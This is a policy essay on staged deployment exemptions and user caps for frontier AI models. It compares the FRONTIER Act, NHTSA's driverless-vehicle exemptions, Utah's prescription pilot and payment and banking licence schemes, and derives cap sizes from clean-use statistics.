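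A ceiling costs more because every applicant must be tested. Imagine 1,000 small models, of which ten are dangerous. A cheap screening test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50 models. The regulator then has to examine about 59 models in full instead of 1,000, and one dangerous model gets through. The cap still limits how many people can use that model, which is its main benefit under this design. If a model had to cross both lines before being regulated, all ten dangerous models would get through, though nobody would pay for testing.

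The screen would be less efficient if dangerous models were rarer. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the regulator would still examine about 50 harmless ones to have a 90% chance of catching it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the dangerous model could do. It also depends on how long the harmless ones have to wait, as EPA's backlog shows.

The EU AI Act is closest to the first design, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on either its capability or its reach. The most detailed American proposal of 2026 requires several conditions at once.

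### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill applies only above a compute threshold. Above that threshold, it sets two higher tiers for developers that have both high revenue and high spending on AI development. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the higher tiers by splitting itself up.

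| Tier | Who is in it | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
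| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

None of these thresholds works like the limit in a staged exemption. A developer whose revenue passes $5 billion must take on a verifier but can keep growing. A large developer needs a current registration to operate a frontier model, but it registers by filing a statement and paying a fee, without a prior government review of the model. The bill does resemble a deployment-based exemption in that developers with little revenue have lighter duties, since revenue roughly follows how much customers use a developer's products.

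Because the tiers require both revenue and spending, they produce odd results. A laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years on a very capable model and sold nothing would stay out of the large tier because it had no revenue. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a report, since that duty begins with deployment. It would still have to report a serious incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of the model. But it wouldn't have to send the government the summaries of risk from internal use that a large developer must send, normally every three months.

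Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. But if a compute threshold is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If models below the threshold came to match those it originally covered, only Congress could extend the law to them.

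The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, including internal use, regardless of the developer's revenue tier. The Secretary would first have to find that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

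An emergency order could be narrower than a shutdown and apply only to particular users, uses or channels of access. For example, the Secretary might let hospitals keep a model while cutting off the general public. The order would also cover models that the developer makes by modifying the original. It would limit deployment, but only after somebody has judged the model dangerous, so it can't replace that judgement.

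The Secretary would first have to learn of the danger. A very large developer's outside verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A smaller frontier developer has no such verifier, so the Secretary would depend on its incident reports, tips from the public, or the government's own tests. The bill provides neither incident reports nor emergency orders for models below the compute gate. It would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which could make it harder for a state to cover those models.

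### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The case for tiers based on spending rests on *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They proposed that the law single out large AI developers rather than models. Developers would be identified by features such as their spending on AI research and development. Many of regulators' concerns apply to the whole company. Security against theft, how staff use unreleased models, and how the company handles employees' warnings don't change with each new release.

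A trigger based on a company's research spending avoids several difficulties with model-based triggers. A developer can keep one training run under a compute threshold, but hiding billions of dollars of spending is harder. Shifting computation from training to answering questions doesn't change its total research budget. A company also knows its tier in advance and doesn't have to work out whether an update counts as a new model. The duties can also apply to internal deployment, before the company has any customers.

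One objection is that small developers can also build risky models. A company might spend $50 million on a specialised biology model that was far less capable than a general chatbot overall but better at designing viruses. A rule based only on total spending would not cover it.

Supporters can reply that the biggest spenders will probably reach a dangerous ability first. But as with a compute threshold, that doesn't address the smaller developers who reach it later and are the most likely to use an exemption. Although the leaders' experience would help a regulator know what to test for, it wouldn't make a small developer's model any safer.

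Developer size can still serve as an extra ground for denying the exemption. A law could presume that companies in the top spending tier need full authorisation for new general-purpose models, even for a launch to 5,000 people. These companies are the most likely to have a model with new abilities, and they can afford the review. They could ask for an exception when releasing something plainly modest, such as a tool that removes noise from recordings. Other developers' models would still have to pass a capability test to qualify for the exemption.

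### Conditions to write into the exemption

For frontier AI, the capability ceiling is the best of the three combinations, because it is the only one that keeps out a model nobody has tested. The drafter then has to turn it into conditions that a developer must meet before its first user:

- **A minimum capability screen.** The developer tests the model for serious help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, with its usual refusals switched off. An outside laboratory repeats at least a sample of the tests. If the result is unclear when the review period ends, the model goes to full review. The regulator has to approve entry in writing, so that a backlog delays applicants without letting untested models through.
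- **Security.** The developer protects the weights against theft by outsiders and copying by staff. Without this, a thief could run the model for any number of people while the official count stayed under the cap. The standard should depend on the model, since a homework helper doesn't need the protection of a model that narrowly passed the screen.
- **Incident reporting.** The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are a possible starting point: 72 hours for a serious incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury. A trial period also needs reports of smaller failures, because the regulator will use them to decide whether to let the model grow. The duty should cover internal use from the first day.
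- **Vetted users.** The developer checks who its users are and what they want the model for, and keeps records that let it close an account. Full identity checks would be excessive for a translation app. They make more sense for a model that could help with an attack if its screening result was wrong.
- **No release of weights.** The developer keeps the model on servers that it or a contracted host controls, and doesn't let customers download it. If it later wants to publish the weights, it applies for full authorisation first, however few users it has. In the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights can likewise count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report.

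The history of PFAS suggests adding an expiry date to the exemption. EPA's exemptions continued until a company gave one up or the agency revoked it, and hundreds outlasted the policy that had allowed them. If an AI exemption lapsed after a year, the developer would have to pass the current screen to renew it, and the regulator would not have to prove that a model it once exempted had become dangerous. A year may be too long for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since better tools can add to its abilities within months. For such models, the law could also require a new screen after any major change to the model or the software around it.

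## Setting the cap and the steps above it

Once a model has met the entry conditions, the regulator has to decide how widely people may use it. The regulator can calculate each limit from the model's record so far, if it first decides how many serious events it is prepared to risk. A limit calculated this way is easier to defend than a round number such as 10,000 users.

### Deriving a number from a clean record

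Suppose people have used a model N times without a serious event, such as an answer that puts somebody in hospital. The true rate of such events, p per use, could still be above zero. If the uses are independent, the chance of N clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so

95% upper bound on the event rate ≈ 3/N

If the rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After 10,000 clean uses, for example, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

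Now let k be the number of events the regulator would accept in the next stage if the true rate were as bad as the bound. A stage of M uses would then produce 3M/N events on average, so the largest acceptable stage is

M = kN/3

With k = 1 and 10,000 clean uses, the next stage may hold about 3,300 uses. If that stage is also clean, the total rises to about 13,300 and the following stage may hold about 4,400. Each clean stage multiplies the total by 1 + k/3.

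| Events accepted per stage (k) | Growth in total uses per stage | Stages from 10,000 to 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33% | about 2,770 |
| 1 | 33% | about 32 |
| 3 | 100% | 14 |
| 10 | 333% | 7 |

If each stage lasts a month, growth to 100 million uses takes over two and a half years with k = 1 and seven months with k = 10. Choosing k is a value judgement that depends on how severe the event is and how much good the model does. The true rate may be far below the bound, so k is not a forecast.

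The first row shows why this method can't rule out catastrophic risk. For an event that could kill thousands of people, a regulator might accept at most 0.01 expected events per stage. At one stage a month, the model would need about 230 years to reach 100 million uses, so evidence about that kind of harm has to come from capability tests.

A law that caps users must also convert the number of uses into a number of people. After a million clean uses, with k = 10, the next stage may include about 3.3 million uses. If each person makes ten requests a day for 30 days, that is enough for about 11,000 people. Heavier use would use up the allowance early, so the developer needs to track requests as well as accounts.

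The formula can't set the cap for the first stage, because a new model has no clean uses yet. The regulator has to base that cap on test results, or let the developer build up a record of clean uses while people check each answer before anyone acts on it.

The law also needs a rule for what happens after an event. With one event in N uses, the upper bound on the event rate rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and with two it rises to about 6.3/N. After one event, the next stage would therefore allow kN/4.7 uses, about a third fewer than after none. A law that permanently froze growth at the first event would eventually stop almost every popular model, because even a model that causes one event per ten million uses would be expected to cause ten in 100 million.

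### When past use is a poor guide

The N clean uses are evidence about the version of the model that people used. If the developer updates the model, the cautious approach is to restart the count at zero, but few frequently updated models would then advance many stages. A regulator could instead give the new version partial credit. If the regulator counted a tenth of the old version's ten million clean uses, the bound would be 3 in a million instead of 3 in ten million, and the next stage would be a tenth as large. The right fraction depends on how much the update changed the model, which the formula doesn't measure.

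The calculation also treats each use as a separate trial. If a company sends requests in batches of 100 that succeed or fail together, a million uses amount to only 10,000 trials, and the true bound is 100 times higher than the one the formula gives. The problem is worse when a single fault could affect everyone. If 1,000 hospitals depend on the same model, each day is one trial of whether a bad update disables them all. Thirty days without such a failure show only that its chance is below about 10% a day, however many patients the hospitals treat.

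Later users may also differ from early ones. A chatbot's clean record among office workers is weak evidence of how teenagers will fare with it. If the regulator knows of such a difference, it can count each group separately and admit teenagers in their own small stages. This slows growth and helps only with differences that someone has thought of.

### What near misses add

Serious events are rare, so a regulator may wait a long time to learn much from their absence. Near misses are more common. Suppose that only one in 100 dangerous answers about medicines leads to a hospital admission, because most people notice the mistake or ask a pharmacist. If a million uses produce no admissions, the upper bound is 3 admissions per million uses. If the developer also finds 20 dangerous answers in those uses, the upper bound on dangerous answers is about 29 per million, which implies an upper bound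 of about 0.29 admissions per million. For the same k, the next stage could then be roughly ten times as large as the admissions data alone would allow.

This shortcut depends on the ratio of one in 100. If later users trust the chatbot more and check less, the ratio gets worse and the next stage will be too big. The shortcut also depends on finding the near misses, since a low count can mean a safe model or poor reporting. Even without a reliable ratio, a sudden rise in near misses after an update gives the regulator a reason to pause growth before anyone is hurt.

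### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's prescription renewal pilot has a simple ladder of this kind. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, a company, to use an AI system to renew common prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Ars Technica reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

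The doctors' review solves the problem of the first stage, because the system builds a record while doctors are checking for mistakes. Counting each class of drug separately helps with differences between uses, since a good record on blood-pressure tablets doesn't allow the system to renew antidepressants without review.

But 250 renewals are too few to show that serious errors are rare. If all 250 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1.2%. A system that makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of showing none in the review, yet would make about 100 in 100,000 renewals. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 renewals in each class and find no serious errors.

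Utah had other grounds for confidence, since the patients had already taken the medicines and the pilot excluded some riskier drugs, such as strong painkillers. The number 250 makes most sense as a check for frequent, obvious mistakes. Reaching it brings lighter supervision, which is the opposite of how a deployment cap works.

### The American exemption for driverless vehicles

US vehicle law has a true deployment cap. Federal safety standards require equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and driver-operated brakes, so a robotaxi designed without it can't comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, can grant temporary exemptions under rules known as Part 555. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four possible grounds for an exemption.

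| Ground for exemption | Limit on size | Longest period | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Only for manufacturers that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the latest year | 3 years | Substantial hardship and a good-faith attempt to comply |
| New safety feature | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | The feature is at least as safe as the standard requires |
| Low-emission vehicle | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | The exemption would not unreasonably reduce safety |
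| Equal overall safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies |

NHTSA must also find that an exemption is in the public interest, and it must let the public comment before it decides. A robotaxi company that relies on equal overall safety therefore has to make its safety case before it deploys any exempt vehicle commercially. If NHTSA wrongly accepts that case, the cap limits the damage. The exemption process combines the capability ceiling from the previous section with a limit on fleet size.

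The limit applies to vehicles built, and those vehicles can keep running after the manufacturing period ends, subject to the exemption's terms. A company could have 5,000 on the road after two years and add 2,500 a year if NHTSA renewed the exemption, much as PFAS could build up under a yearly limit on tonnage. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires can continue building until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can change or end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that was based on false information.

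On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted an exemption that lets Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, commercially deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). It was the first Part 555 exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle with no manual controls, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

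The conditions address several weaknesses of a simple vehicle count. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases, which can affect whether earlier miles still count as evidence. Every month it must report near misses or similar events, such as lane departures, traffic citations, and disengagements of the automated system. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. If NHTSA finds an imminent danger, it can order the whole fleet to stop.

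NHTSA plans to put conditions like these in *operational authorisations*, which it can revise during the exemption. A company starts with a limited authorisation and can later ask to operate in new places or with new capabilities. The regulator can then expand what each vehicle is allowed to do, step by step, without raising the limit on the number of vehicles. This makes the arrangement more like a staged exemption for an AI model, whose risk also depends on what its users are allowed to do with it.

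The exemption has been slow to obtain. In NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*, Duffy agreed with critics that the process took years, and promised better instructions and faster handling. Even with a small cap, an application can still take a long time to assess because the agency has to judge whether an unfamiliar vehicle is as safe as a normal one.

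### The attempt to raise the cap to 90,000

In February 2026, Representative Brett Guthrie introduced the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and extended exemptions to as long as five years. One company could then have built up to 450,000 exempt vehicles before it needed a renewal.

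The bill gave NHTSA a year to decide on a complete application. If the agency missed the deadline, the application would count as approved, unless NHTSA had explained in writing what was missing. EPA had recently abandoned a similar rule for chemicals.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee seems to have dropped Guthrie's increase. The table of contents of its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated May 19, has no section on general exemptions. The committee approved the bill by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* notes that this version had no major provisions on autonomous vehicles, so the vote doesn't show whether members supported a higher cap.

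A companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), did not contain the 90,000 figure when Representative Bob Latta introduced it. It would require each manufacturer to prepare a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. States could not ban a system whose manufacturer had prepared one. The bill would also make many exemptions unnecessary by preventing the safety standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles built to drive themselves, as long as passengers could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out.

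That bill advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, and critics were concerned about limits on state regulation and insufficient data. Brooks (2026), testifying in January for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". These objections were mainly about who would regulate the vehicles and what companies would have to disclose, rather than the size of the fleet.

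In May, a House committee approved a wider transport bill that left out the SELF DRIVE Act. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written in the summer of 2026, said Congress was unlikely to pass a framework for passenger vehicles in the current session.

Some local legislators want a much lower cap. A revised bill in Washington, DC would limit each operator to 200 driverless vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The Eno Center reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version, companies complained that vehicle caps and a mileage tax could hold back the industry. The bill also aims to protect drivers' jobs and public transport, so its sponsors might want a low cap even if everyone agreed that the vehicles were safe.

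### Could 2,500 vehicles show that the technology is safe?

One way to judge these numbers is by how much evidence each fleet would produce. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This follows from the 3/N bound, since the human rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million.

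Assume that each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, and that the fleet is at full size from the first day.

| Fleet | Miles driven per year | Time to reach 275 million miles | Deaths per year at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 million | 27.5 years | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 125 million | 2.2 years | 1.4 |
| 90,000 | 4.5 billion | 22 days | 49 |

By this measure, 2,500 is a reasonable number. If Zoox built its full allowance at a steady pace over two years, the growing fleet would drive about 250 million miles in that time, almost the required distance. A fleet of 200 would take decades to provide the same evidence about deaths, although it could provide some evidence about minor crashes, which are much more common. A fleet of 90,000 would take about three weeks, which is barely enough time for the regulator to investigate a crash.

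The 90,000 figure is easier to defend as a second stage. After 275 million miles without a death, a regulator that set k at 49 deaths could allow another 4.5 billion miles, which is a year of driving for 90,000 vehicles. Human drivers would cause about the same number of deaths over that distance, so if the robotaxis replaced human-driven trips, the regulator would be accepting no more deaths than before, even in the bad case. For many uses of a new AI model, the regulator has to choose k without such a baseline.

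A regulator that required 275 million miles without a death would also turn away many vehicles that were safer than human drivers. A fleet with exactly the human fatality rate has a 5% chance of passing, one that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Software updates add to the difficulty, since a company that changes its driving system every few months may never drive 275 million miles with one version.

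### What economic theory supports

Two results from economists' work on similar problems support parts of a staged exemption. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a developer that repeatedly decides whether to take a technology further and privately learns about its harms and benefits along the way. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or limits but doesn't know what the developer might learn.

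They find that a hard quota, with no extra tax on activity below it, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result however the developer learns. Without the tax, the developer stays as responsive as possible to new information, including bad news that might persuade it to stop. The quota guards against a developer that becomes a little more optimistic at each step and never stops. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota accordingly.

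This is a good argument for a fixed stopping point that the regulator can move as evidence comes in, but it assumes that the regulator wants to protect against the worst case rather than get the best average outcome. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the activity and enforce the limit, which it can't do once the developer has published a model's weights.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast society should adopt a risky technology. The best path in their model is gradual, starting with little use and usually speeding up as time passes without a disaster. A ladder with a constant k has a similar shape, since each stage is larger than the last. They also find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

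The result depends on damage that society can't fully reverse. If every business could drop the technology at no cost when a problem appeared, there would be much less reason to wait. The developer of a closed model can switch it off quickly, but a hospital that has dismissed its clerks can't rehire them as fast. In the basic version of the model, people also learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. The result therefore supports caution while evidence arrives, but it doesn't show that a small deployment would produce that evidence.

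Neither model gives a number for the cap. To set one, a regulator would still have to estimate the damage, the benefits and the speed of learning, and regulators often want a cap because they lack those estimates.

### What experts said about staged deployment

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures, including staged deployment. They described this as starting with few applications and users, then widening access as careful monitoring increased confidence in the model. A developer would also have to go through these stages before publishing the weights.

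At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues identified eight as priorities, based on how strongly experts agreed that a measure would work and how often they included it in their preferred combinations. Staged deployment was not among them, but several of the eight would be parts of a well-designed exemption. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91% of experts agreed that reporting incidents and near misses would be effective, 62 to 87% said the same of outside audits before release, and 51 to 78% said the same of limits on risk or capability that would halt a model when it crossed them.

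The ranking is modest evidence against relying on staged deployment alone. It doesn't show that the experts thought staged deployment was useless, and the survey collected opinions about effectiveness, not actual results. The experts also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only about 8% of them came from industry.

Deliberate misuse is the clearest reason for a low ranking, because attackers can wait. Somebody who can't get one of the first 10,000 places can try again when the cap is ten million. The early stages will produce a clean record, partly because the attacker wasn't there, and the regulator will use that record to justify raising the cap. Staged deployment works much better for accidents, because nobody is delaying them until the cap rises.

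### Who may change the number

Congress wrote the 2,500-vehicle limit into the statute, so NHTSA can't raise it. If Zoox's first vehicles drove 100 million miles without a serious injury, the agency could let them operate in more cities but could not exempt a 2,501st vehicle that year. Companies can plan around a fixed cap, and officials can't raise it for a favoured applicant. But if the number turns out to be wrong, the legislature has to change it, and the 90,000-vehicle proposal shows how easily a change can get lost in a larger negotiation.

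An agency can respond faster and in more detail. EPA, for example, made PFAS ineligible for the low-volume exemption by changing its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would similarly let the Transportation Secretary limit the number of vehicles, mileage, revenue or duration of commercial services that run as part of testing, and set different limits in different places.

An agency may still use that freedom badly. The European Commission, for example, has been slow to update the AI Act's compute threshold. An agency can also be too eager to raise a limit if its political leaders want the industry to grow. NHTSA, which had to decide whether Zoox's vehicles were safe enough, announced their exemption as part of an effort to accelerate innovation and cut red tape.

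For frontier AI, the legislature and the agency should probably divide the decision. The legislature would set the entry conditions, a maximum k for each kind of serious event, and an outer limit for exempt models. The agency would calculate each stage from the model's record and publish the figures, so that outsiders could check the arithmetic and challenge the assumptions about updates or new groups of users. It could choose a smaller stage than the formula allows, but not a larger one.

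The agency should also be able to lower a cap immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. The developer may lose customers while it waits, but a serious accident can't be undone. Raising a cap should require a written decision based on data from the latest stage. If the agency misses its deadline, the old cap should stay in force.

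## Moving from the exemption to full authorisation

Suppose a chatbot has a cap of one million users, and the number of people who want to use it doubles every month. Its developer applies for full authorisation on the day it reaches the cap, and the regulator takes six months to decide. By the time of the decision, the chatbot has 64 million users (1 million × 2^6) if it was allowed to keep growing, or one million if it had to stop at the cap.

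A freeze would cut use during the review period from about 91 million user-months to 6 million, where one user-month is one person using the chatbot for a month. Without one, the regulator would find it much harder to refuse authorisation, because it would be taking the chatbot away from 64 million people, some of whom would have built their work around it. Legislators therefore need to decide what happens at the cap before any service reaches it.

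### Noticing, notifying and freezing

The developer will usually know before the regulator that the count has passed the cap, at least for a closed model. A regulator that relies on monthly reports may be using a count that has since doubled. The developer should therefore have the duty to notify, and the deadline should run from the day the count passes the cap. If it ran from the day the developer noticed, a developer that counted carelessly would get more time than a careful one.

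Notice at the cap is already late. With monthly doubling, notice at 80% of the cap gives the regulator about ten days' warning, and notice at half the cap gives it a month. To have a decision by the time it reaches the cap, a developer has to apply when its number of users is

cap ÷ 2^(review time ÷ doubling time)

For a cap of one million and a six-month review, this gives:

| Time for users to double | Users after the review, without a freeze | Users at which the developer would have to apply to avoid a freeze |
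|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 million | about 15,600 |
| 2 months | 8 million | 125,000 |
| 3 months | 4 million | 250,000 |
| 6 months | 2 million | 500,000 |

The fastest-growing developer would have to apply before limited use had produced much evidence. The regulator could start by reviewing the test results and security arrangements, then add usage data each month. But it might still lack enough evidence when the chatbot reached the cap, so applying early can shorten a freeze but may not prevent one.

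If the harm depends on the number of requests or running agents, the law should freeze that number as well as the number of users. The developer could still replace users who leave and keep a waiting list.

Existing users should normally keep their access during the review, because the regulator accepted the risk of a million users when it granted the exemption. They should lose access only if the review uncovers a danger that would have disqualified the model from the exemption.

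If the regulator misses its deadline, the old limit should stay in force, as with any decision to raise a cap. But officials who face no consequences for delay may never decide, so the developer should be able to ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

The consequences of being refused full authorisation should depend on the reason for the refusal. A developer that hasn't yet shown how its chatbot affects teenagers could stay at one million users and apply again. If tests show that the model gives serious help with weapons, the exemption should end and the developer should withdraw the model.

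### Payment firms that can keep growing

British payment law requires firms that outgrow a simple registration to apply for full authorisation, but does not impose a freeze. A small payment institution moves money for customers under this registration instead of full authorisation. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) cap its payments at an average of €3 million a month over 12 months, including those made by its agents in the UK. A new firm can qualify using projected payments. A firm that exceeds the cap and wants to stay in business must apply for full authorisation within 30 days of becoming aware of the change.

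The registration rules don't require the firm to hold its payments at the limit while it waits. But the firm takes a risk by growing past the limit, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, can then cancel its registration. Small firms that issue electronic money have a second limit. According to the FCA's *Apply to become an electronic money or a payment institution*, they must seek full authorisation if they expect to have more than €5 million of e-money outstanding on average.

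Like Ofcom's six-month average for online services, the 12-month average is slow to respond to sudden growth. If a firm handles €1 million a month for a year and its volume then doubles every month, it is handling €16 million a month when its average first passes €3 million. It then has 30 days to apply, during which its volume doubles again.

This is probably tolerable for payments, since few firms grow that fast and a customer's loss is usually limited to the money in transit. A regulator who copied the rule for AI would accept much more uncertainty, because the extra users might bring harms that did not occur in the smaller group.

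### Australia's restricted bank licence

In 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, introduced a restricted licence for new banks that could not yet meet its full standards. Banks with this licence could not grow past its limit. APRA explained at the launch that they had to meet the full standards within two years or leave the industry.

APRA's *ADIs* (2021) describes a later version of the rules. An ADI, or authorised deposit-taking institution, is in effect a bank. A restricted bank could hold at most A$2 million in protected deposits and at most A$250,000 from any one customer, so eight customers could be enough to reach the A$2 million limit. APRA expected new depositors to be staff, their families and their friends. The bank could advertise to the public and build a waiting list, but people on it could not open accounts until the bank had a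 full licence.

APRA relaxed some rules during the restricted period, such as the minimum number of independent directors. But to get a full licence, a restricted bank had to meet the same requirements as one that applied directly. Before accepting deposits, it also needed a plan to repay them from its own money and close down.

APRA revised the scheme in 2021 after a review found that it needed to focus more on whether a new bank could last and less on the short-term ambition of getting a licence (APRA 2021). Banking Day's *APRA raises the bar* reported that the change followed two disappointments: one new bank, Xinja, had handed back its licence, and another, 86 400, had sold itself to a big bank. Xinja's exit can't have prompted the review, though, because APRA announced the review in August 2020 and Xinja did not begin returning deposits until December.

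Under the revised rules, a restricted bank had to launch a deposit product and an income-earning product, such as a loan, on a small scale before it could get a full licence. An AI law needs a similar condition, because a developer that has no users during its exempt period has no record to show the regulator.

Xinja's closure also shows the value of an exit plan. When Xinja announced that it would stop being a bank, it had 37,884 customers and more than A$252 million in deposits, about 126 times the restricted limit. It completed its exit in about five weeks, after transferring the last 4,176 accounts to the bank NAB, according to FX News Group's *Australian regulator revokes Xinja Bank’s ADI licence* (2021). An AI developer's exit plan could let users export their records and move business customers to another model.

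APRA confirmed in *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework* (May 2026) that it was discontinuing the restricted licence. Its earlier paper, *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2025), reported that APRA had granted seven restricted licences since 2018 and that five of those banks had gone on to full licences. Two banks that used this route later left the industry. By 2025, nobody had applied for a restricted licence in more than four years. Applicants had found it hard to raise money, even after they got the licence or launched products.

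The deposit cap may have contributed to the difficulty. A restricted bank normally needed at least A$4 million of its own capital to accept at most A$2 million in protected deposits. If it earned three percentage points more on its loans than it paid depositors, a full A$2 million in deposits would bring in A$60,000 a year. The bank could have other business, but the deposits would hardly pay for the work of becoming a full bank. A cap on an AI service can likewise be too low if the developer can't earn or raise enough money under it to get through the review.

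Slow reviews made this worse. APRA usually decided within 90 days of receiving a "substantially complete" application, but it expected applicants to take 12 to 18 months to reach that point. In practice, licensing took 20 months on average and sometimes more than three years. Under the replacement scheme, an applicant has 12 months from applying to show that it meets the criteria, and APRA aims to decide within the following three months. APRA will also publish refusals.

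An AI law should likewise count the decision deadline from the day the developer applies, since counting only from when officials deem the application complete puts no limit on the total wait. It should also suspend the exemption's expiry date during the review. APRA once had to extend a restricted licence partly because its own change of approach had affected the bank, according to FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank’s licence as restricted ADI*.

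### Staying under the line

Some developers will try to avoid crossing the cap. A developer with a cap of one million users could offer the same chatbot through three subsidiaries with 900,000 users each. It could also license the chatbot to resellers, or make a small change and release it under a new name each time the user count approached the cap.

Adding up a model's users across companies, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would include those who use it through subsidiaries and resellers, much as British payment law counts agents' payments towards a firm's total. A developer that wants a new count for a modified model should have to show that the model differs enough from the original to need its own assessment. APRA instead limited eligibility for its restricted licence, which companies in the same group as an existing bank or any large corporation were unlikely to get.

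Turning customers away is harder to prevent, because a developer that does so is obeying the law. Suppose a developer earns $10 a year per user, before the $5 million annual cost of full authorisation. At the exemption's cap of one million users, it earns $10 million a year. It would need 1.5 million users to earn as much after full authorisation, so a developer that expects to attract between 1 million and 1.5 million users makes more money by stopping at the cap.

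Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, finds that this incentive to stay small can be either too strong or too weak from society's point of view. For example, suppose that each exempt user causes $4 of harm a year and each authorised user causes $1, and leave aside what the service is worth to its users. A developer that could attract 1.4 million people earns $1 million more by staying at the cap. Its incentive to do so is too strong, because staying at the cap causes $4 million of harm, compared with $1.4 million if it grew and obtained authorisation.

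Now suppose that authorisation reduces the harm only to $3.50 per user, and that the developer could attract 1.6 million users. Growing would earn it $1 million more but raise the harm from $4 million to $5.6 million. Society would be better off if the developer stayed small, so the incentive to do so is too weak. A regulator who sees developers staying just below the cap therefore can't tell whether this is a problem without knowing how much authorisation reduces the harm per user.

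French labour law produced a well-known cluster of this kind. Firms that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies* (2012) that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates from data for 1995 to 2007 that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms. It puts the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

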